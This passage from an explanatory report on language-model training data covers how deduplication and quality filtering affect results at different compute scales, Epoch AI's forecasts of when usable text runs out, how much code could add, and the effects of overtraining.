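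| How they chose the documents | Average over 22 tasks |
|---|---|
| At random, keeping or dropping each group of copies as a whole | 34.1 |
| At random, after removing all duplicates | 41.7 |
| At random, treating each copy separately | 44.4 |
| One copy of each document that occurred at least seven times | 45.8 |

Training on many copies of the same document did the most harm, but documents with many copies were better than average. Random sampling from the original data selects these documents more often, and removing duplicates first eliminates this advantage. The 2023 deduplication rule discarded widely copied documents altogether, which may be one reason it helped so little on C4.

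Developers can instead choose how many copies of each document to use. Fang and colleagues rated each document by the worse of two rankings, one from a quality classifier and one from its original number of copies. When unique text was plentiful, taking one copy of each of the best documents worked best, with a score of 46.1. When they had only about twice as much data as they needed, including more documents and repeating the best ones worked better. A developer short of text can therefore loosen the filter and still give the best documents more weight.

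### Training without a filter

Mohri and colleagues studied filtering without a limit on compute. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters to it, and trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version. They tuned the weight decay and length of training for every model, allowing as many epochs as were useful.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
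|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that pass deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass the three rules below and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
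| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |

With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the highest loss. In models with at least 330 million parameters, it beat all five filtered versions after enough epochs. The tests measured loss on three collections of clean text, which should if anything have favoured the filters. DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage with only 14 million training tokens, but the unfiltered sample also beat it when Mohri and colleagues gave that filter 100 million.

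They then added deliberately bad data. In one test, they shuffled the words within new web pages and added up to eight times as much of this text as the original sample contained. The smallest model got worse. At 330 million parameters, every mixture except the most extreme beat the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris", so a model can learn which words belong together. Models couldn't learn this from documents made of random strings, but those documents did less harm to larger models.

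Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large model can handle bad data in separate components, so that it doesn't interfere with what the model learns from good data. They prove this for a much simpler linear model that learns several tasks with clearly distinguishable inputs. A linear model with enough capacity learns every task perfectly, apart from random noise, while a smaller one can't learn them all.

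Larger pools need more training before the filter stops helping. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered data overtook RefinedWeb after about one epoch on a pool of 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model, it never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool. Mohri and colleagues estimate from such crossing points that raw Common Crawl, at 240 trillion tokens, would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP. They estimate that the largest training runs so far used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

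The estimate extrapolates the measured trend across a 24,000-fold increase in pool size. Mohri and colleagues calculated it in two ways, first assuming four epochs and then assuming 600 tokens per parameter. The two results agree closely, but this offers limited reassurance because the assumptions imply very different models. At 10^30 FLOP, four epochs of Common Crawl would mean a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Assuming 600 tokens per parameter gives about 17 trillion parameters and more than 40 epochs, and very high epoch counts eventually raised the loss in the team's own experiments.

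They list further caveats. Their models all used one standard design and had no later training stages. The full crawl contains a larger proportion of duplicates than a small sample does, and newer crawls contain more AI-generated text. False statements in the data could also do lasting harm. In a small check of pages related to exam questions, an AI model judged that far more supported the correct answer than contradicted it, but rare errors could still get through.

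### Whether any filter survives

All of these studies agree that the right cut-off depends on compute, and that a cut-off chosen for a small model will usually be too strict for a large one. Fang and colleagues argue that filtering remains important however much compute is available, while Mohri and colleagues expect that, with enough compute, training on unfiltered data will beat using any existing filter.

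Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups compared datasets. Fang and colleagues gave both datasets the same compute, and their 12.6-billion-parameter runs used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, some 50 million times less than the predicted crossing point. Mohri and colleagues gave each dataset as much compute as it could use, and they accept that filters still help when compute is limited. For training runs in the coming years, the evidence favours looser filters over none.

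Even with unlimited compute, the case against filters applies only to existing ones. According to Mohri and colleagues, a filter improves a model's answer to a question if it removes a larger share of the relevant documents with wrong answers than of those with right ones. None of the five filters they tested checks whether a page is true.

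## What the findings do to forecasts of when text runs out

The best-known forecast comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by about 2024. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the forecast under the same title, giving a median date of 2028 and an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The new date depends on assumptions about filtering and repetition, so the experiments on both can change it. The revised forecast leaves out code, which could add to the supply.

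### How the forecast builds its stock

The calculation starts with the indexed web, the pages that search engines can find. Villalobos and colleagues estimated its size by choosing 100 words whose frequency they knew from RefinedWeb and looking up how many results Google reported for each. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median of their 100 estimates was also 250 billion, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. They estimated that these pages contain about 510 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 2,000 per page.

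Two adjustments turn this into an effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10% to 40% of the deduplicated text is good enough to train on. They then multiply by 2 to 5 for repetition, although the 2023 repetition law would have allowed about 15. Leaving aside the text lost to deduplication, the sum is roughly:

effective stock = indexed web × usable share × repetition factor

The low values give 510 × 0.1 × 2 = 102 trillion tokens, and the high values give 510 × 0.4 × 5 = 1,020 trillion. The geometric mean of each range (20% and 3.2) gives about 320 trillion, close to the published estimate of 300 trillion, which has a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Under the forecast, a compute-optimal model would use up the stock at about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which means about 400 trillion training tokens at 20 tokens per parameter.

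Later measurements of repetition are consistent with this part of the forecast. Chai and Xiong's results imply that training for five epochs on the same text is about as useful as training once on three times as much fresh text, which is near the middle of the range from 2 to 5.

### Turning multipliers into time

The 2022 forecast treated high-quality text as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers, which gave an estimate of about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web text can train better models than curated collections. Because the web is much larger than those collections, this finding raised the estimate about fivefold, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Allowing for training on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of 2 to 5.

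If training sets grow by a factor g each year, multiplying the stock by k postpones the date by

years gained = ln k / ln g

In the 2024 forecast, training sets grow 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the combined gain of 10 to 25 times delays the point when text runs out by 2.6 to 3.7 years, which accounts for most of the shift in the projected date from 2024 to 2028.

Estimates of annual growth vary. The 2024 forecast gives a range of about 1.9-fold to 3.0-fold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, gives 2.7-fold for frontier language models, while Epoch AI's page on dataset trends gives 3.7-fold. The 2022 forecast reported growth of more than 50% a year, with a median estimate of about 69%, so 1.5-fold growth can serve as a slow case.

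| Growth per year | Stock × 1.33 | Stock × 2 | Stock × 5 | Stock × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8.5 months | 21 months | 4.0 years | 5.1 years |
| 1.9-fold | 5.4 months | 13 months | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 2.4-fold | 3.9 months | 9.5 months | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.7-fold | 3.5 months | 8.4 months | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 3.7-fold | 2.6 months | 6.4 months | 1.2 years | 1.6 years |

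Newly written text adds little to these figures. If the stock of text grows by 3% a year, a doubling of the supply lasts 9.8 months at the 2.4-fold rate, instead of 9.5.

The last column corresponds to the eightfold gain that Muennighoff and colleagues claimed for code and repetition together. The forecast already includes repetition, so adding 2.4 years to the 2028 date would count it twice. Only the doubling from code is missing from the forecast, and at the central growth rate it would delay the date by 9.5 months.

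### How much code there is

Doubling the stock with code takes as many code tokens as text tokens. The 2024 forecast has no separate estimate for code, but the 2022 version counted it as part of high-quality data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there were between 320 billion and 4.2 trillion words of code, based on the size of GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, and assuming that about a quarter of it was current source code and the rest was version history.

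Open datasets now give a more direct count. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 900 billion unique tokens, including documentation and programmers' discussions. They trained their models on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, so they were already repeating the data for up to five epochs.

The largest open collection of code is Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, which holds over 110 terabytes from 224 million GitHub repositories. Hugging Face counts about 4.9 trillion tokens after removing near-duplicates and low-quality files. The crawl dates from August 2025 and leaves out code whose licence restricts reuse.

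The same page lists the previous version's training set at 550 billion tokens, so the filtered supply seems to have grown ninefold in two years. Much of this growth comes from better processing. The unfiltered collection grew only from 67.5 to 113.7 terabytes, about 1.3-fold a year. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news article on the release, reports that a bug had made the earlier version discard too many files. The article also reports that AI models wrote or helped write a substantial amount of the code on GitHub in 2025. The supply of code may therefore grow faster in future, but more of it would be a form of synthetic data.

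A fair comparison sets unique code against unique text, since a developer can repeat both. Taking 20% of the indexed web as usable gives about 100 trillion tokens of text. The 4.9 trillion tokens of code would add 5% to that, which buys about 20 days at the central growth rate. Code would make up less than 5% of the combined data, a smaller share than any of the recommended mixtures need:

| Code share | Code needed for 100 trillion tokens of text | Multiple of The Stack v3's filtered code |
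|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8.7 trillion | 1.8 |
| 25% | 33 trillion | 6.8 |
| 50% | 100 trillion | 20 |

Looser filtering could also yield more code. The filtered part of The Stack v3 has about 3.2 bytes per token. At that ratio, the unfiltered 113.7 terabytes would come to about 35 trillion tokens. In theory this is enough for a 25% share, but the total includes all the near-duplicates and machine-generated files.

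Software Heritage (2026), a non-profit archive, holds 27 billion unique source files and about two petabytes of data. The same conversion would give about 600 trillion tokens, more than the forecast's whole stock of text. However, the archive preserves each project's history and counts successive versions of a file as separate files. Training a model on the hundredth version of a program would add very little if it had already been trained on the other ninety-nine.

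Code is much less scarce at current training sizes. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, of which about 17%, or 2.6 trillion, were code. The Stack v3 could supply nearly twice that much code without repetition. Code runs short as training sets approach the size of the whole web, which is when developers would need a substitute for text under the forecast.

### Languages with little text

For most languages, there is more than enough code to mix with the available text. Estimates of English's share of the web range from about 20% to 59%, and many other languages have only a tiny share. A language with 0.1% of the usable web would have about 100 billion tokens, and the filtered code in The Stack v3 is nearly 50 times as large. A developer could easily fill half or more of the training set with code.

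It is less clear whether adding code would help for languages with little text. Muennighoff and colleagues tested the 50% mix on English text and English tasks. Most of the natural language in public code, such as comments, is also English, so a model would learn little of another language's vocabulary from it and few facts about the places where people speak that language. English web text is also plentiful and resembles the missing text more closely than Python does. The case for code therefore depends on whether it works better than adding English text, which the English-only experiments did not test.

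### A usable share that changes with compute

The forecast uses a range for the usable share of the web, but it doesn't let that share rise as training runs grow. The filtering experiments suggest that it should, because the best cut-off gets looser with more compute. If the share rose from 20% to 40%, the stock of text would double and would run out 9.5 months later. If every page were used, the stock would be five times its original size and would run out 1.8 years later than at 20%.

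Both figures are too generous, because they count the extra pages as equal to the ones the filter had already accepted. They are also calculated as if filtering and repetition multiplied the supply independently. Consider a developer who needs 400 trillion training tokens. Four passes over the best 100 trillion would supply them, and so would two passes over the best 200 trillion, which may well produce a better model. To double the number of training tokens, the developer would have to make four passes over the larger, poorer collection.

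Both ends of the forecast's range have the same problem. The low end combines strict filtering with little repetition, which a developer short of text would have no reason to choose. The high end assumes that a loosely filtered 40% of the web holds its value over as many passes as a strictly filtered 10%. In the image–caption experiments of Goyal and colleagues, poorer data was worth less from the start and also lost value when repeated. The true range is therefore probably narrower than 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, but still wide because the size of the web is uncertain.

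Villalobos and colleagues do not expect much from better data selection. They cite one study in which removing poor data helped less than tripling the dataset would have, and another in which selection helped about as much as adding 20% more data. At the central growth rate, these gains equal less than 15 months and about two and a half months of dataset growth, respectively. But the studies measured the benefit of choosing better data, and a developer who is running out of text needs to know how much worse the rejected pages are.

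Removing all filters would help too late to change the 2028 date. Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered Common Crawl will beat RefinedWeb at about 10^30 FLOP, 20 times the compute at which the stock is forecast to run out. At the four- to fivefold annual growth Epoch AI expects until 2030, training compute would take about two years to increase that much.

The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the forecast uses the whole indexed web, while Mohri and colleagues use the smaller Common Crawl and make different assumptions about training. The difference in pool size probably widens the gap between the numbers, since filters stay useful for longer on a larger pool. For now, partly loosening filters is the realistic way to gain time.

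### Recent training sets and overtraining

The largest disclosed training sets have kept growing since the forecast. Epoch AI lists 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in April 2024, then 30 trillion for Llama 4 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, two large models from the summer of 2025, used 16 trillion and 23 trillion. The developers of all five models released the weights, so the leading closed models may use more.

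The list also gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which would be half the effective stock. That figure was probably inferred from compute. Dividing the listed compute by 6 and by 150 trillion gives about 5 billion parameters, which matches the number active for each token.

Training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2027 if they grew 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion. They would reach that size at the end of 2026 at 3.7-fold a year, and in mid-2030 at 1.5-fold. The growth rate therefore affects the date far more than any plausible contribution from code.

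Epoch AI expects that growth in human-written training data may slow because developers are spending more of their compute on reasoning training, which uses small sets of problems with checkable answers. The model generates most of the text itself. Even so, *AI in 2030* finds that training runs could use all public human text before 2030.

Overtraining brings forward the date when text runs out. An overtrained model is smaller than the compute-optimal one and trains on more tokens, which makes it cheaper to run. For a fixed compute budget, multiplying the number of tokens per parameter by k multiplies the total number of tokens by √k. Overtraining by a factor of 5 therefore takes 2.2 times as much data, which brings exhaustion forward by about 11 months at the central growth rate. A factor of 100 takes 10 times as much data and brings it forward by about 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues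 reach similar dates, 2027 and 2025, from a model of how developers could maximise their profits.

Llama 3's 70-billion-parameter version trained on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio. Small models can now use training sets that would once have been big enough for the largest ones. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens, five times as many as the largest Llama 2 model used in 2023.

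Qwen3 went further, training on 36 trillion tokens. Its largest version has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, which makes about 1,600 training tokens per active parameter. This is about 80 times the Chinchilla ratio, although that ratio comes from models that use all their parameters for every token.

Overtraining greatly increases the demand for text. A compute-optimal run the size of the largest so far, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, needs about 41 trillion tokens. At Qwen3's ratio of tokens to parameters, it would need about 370 trillion, more than the central estimate of the entire effective stock. The extreme 2025 date would have required the largest runs to be this heavily overtrained, but Qwen3 used only about a hundredth of the largest run's compute. A developer who wants to save text can instead train a larger model on fewer tokens, though that model would cost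 more to run.

### What happens when the text is gone

Models could keep improving after developers have used all the public text. Developers could keep the training set at 300 trillion tokens and add parameters, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. This reduces only the error from limited model size, so progress eventually levels off. They estimate that undertraining can improve models as much as up to 100 times more compute would with unlimited data. Reaching that limit would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, enough for three to six more years of slowing progress.

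The estimate may be optimistic because it uses the Chinchilla formula, which doesn't account for the growing penalty for training larger models on little unique text. Strong weight decay reduces the penalty, but nobody has tested it near this scale.

Other sources could delay the shortage longer than code could. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social media would delay it by about a year and a half, though training on them would seriously violate users' privacy. Epoch AI suggests that images, audio and video might increase the stock of public data tenfold or more, which would add at least 2.6 years at the central growth rate. That conversion to years assumes that a model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text, the same assumption that proved doubtful for code. Villalobos and colleagues consider learning from other kinds of data promising,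 but they say its benefit can't be quantified without separate scaling experiments.

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues expect developers to overcome the shortage, because spending on data and on more efficient training will rise as text becomes scarce. In their first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), they put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040 at about 20%, a figure they got by polling some of their colleagues.
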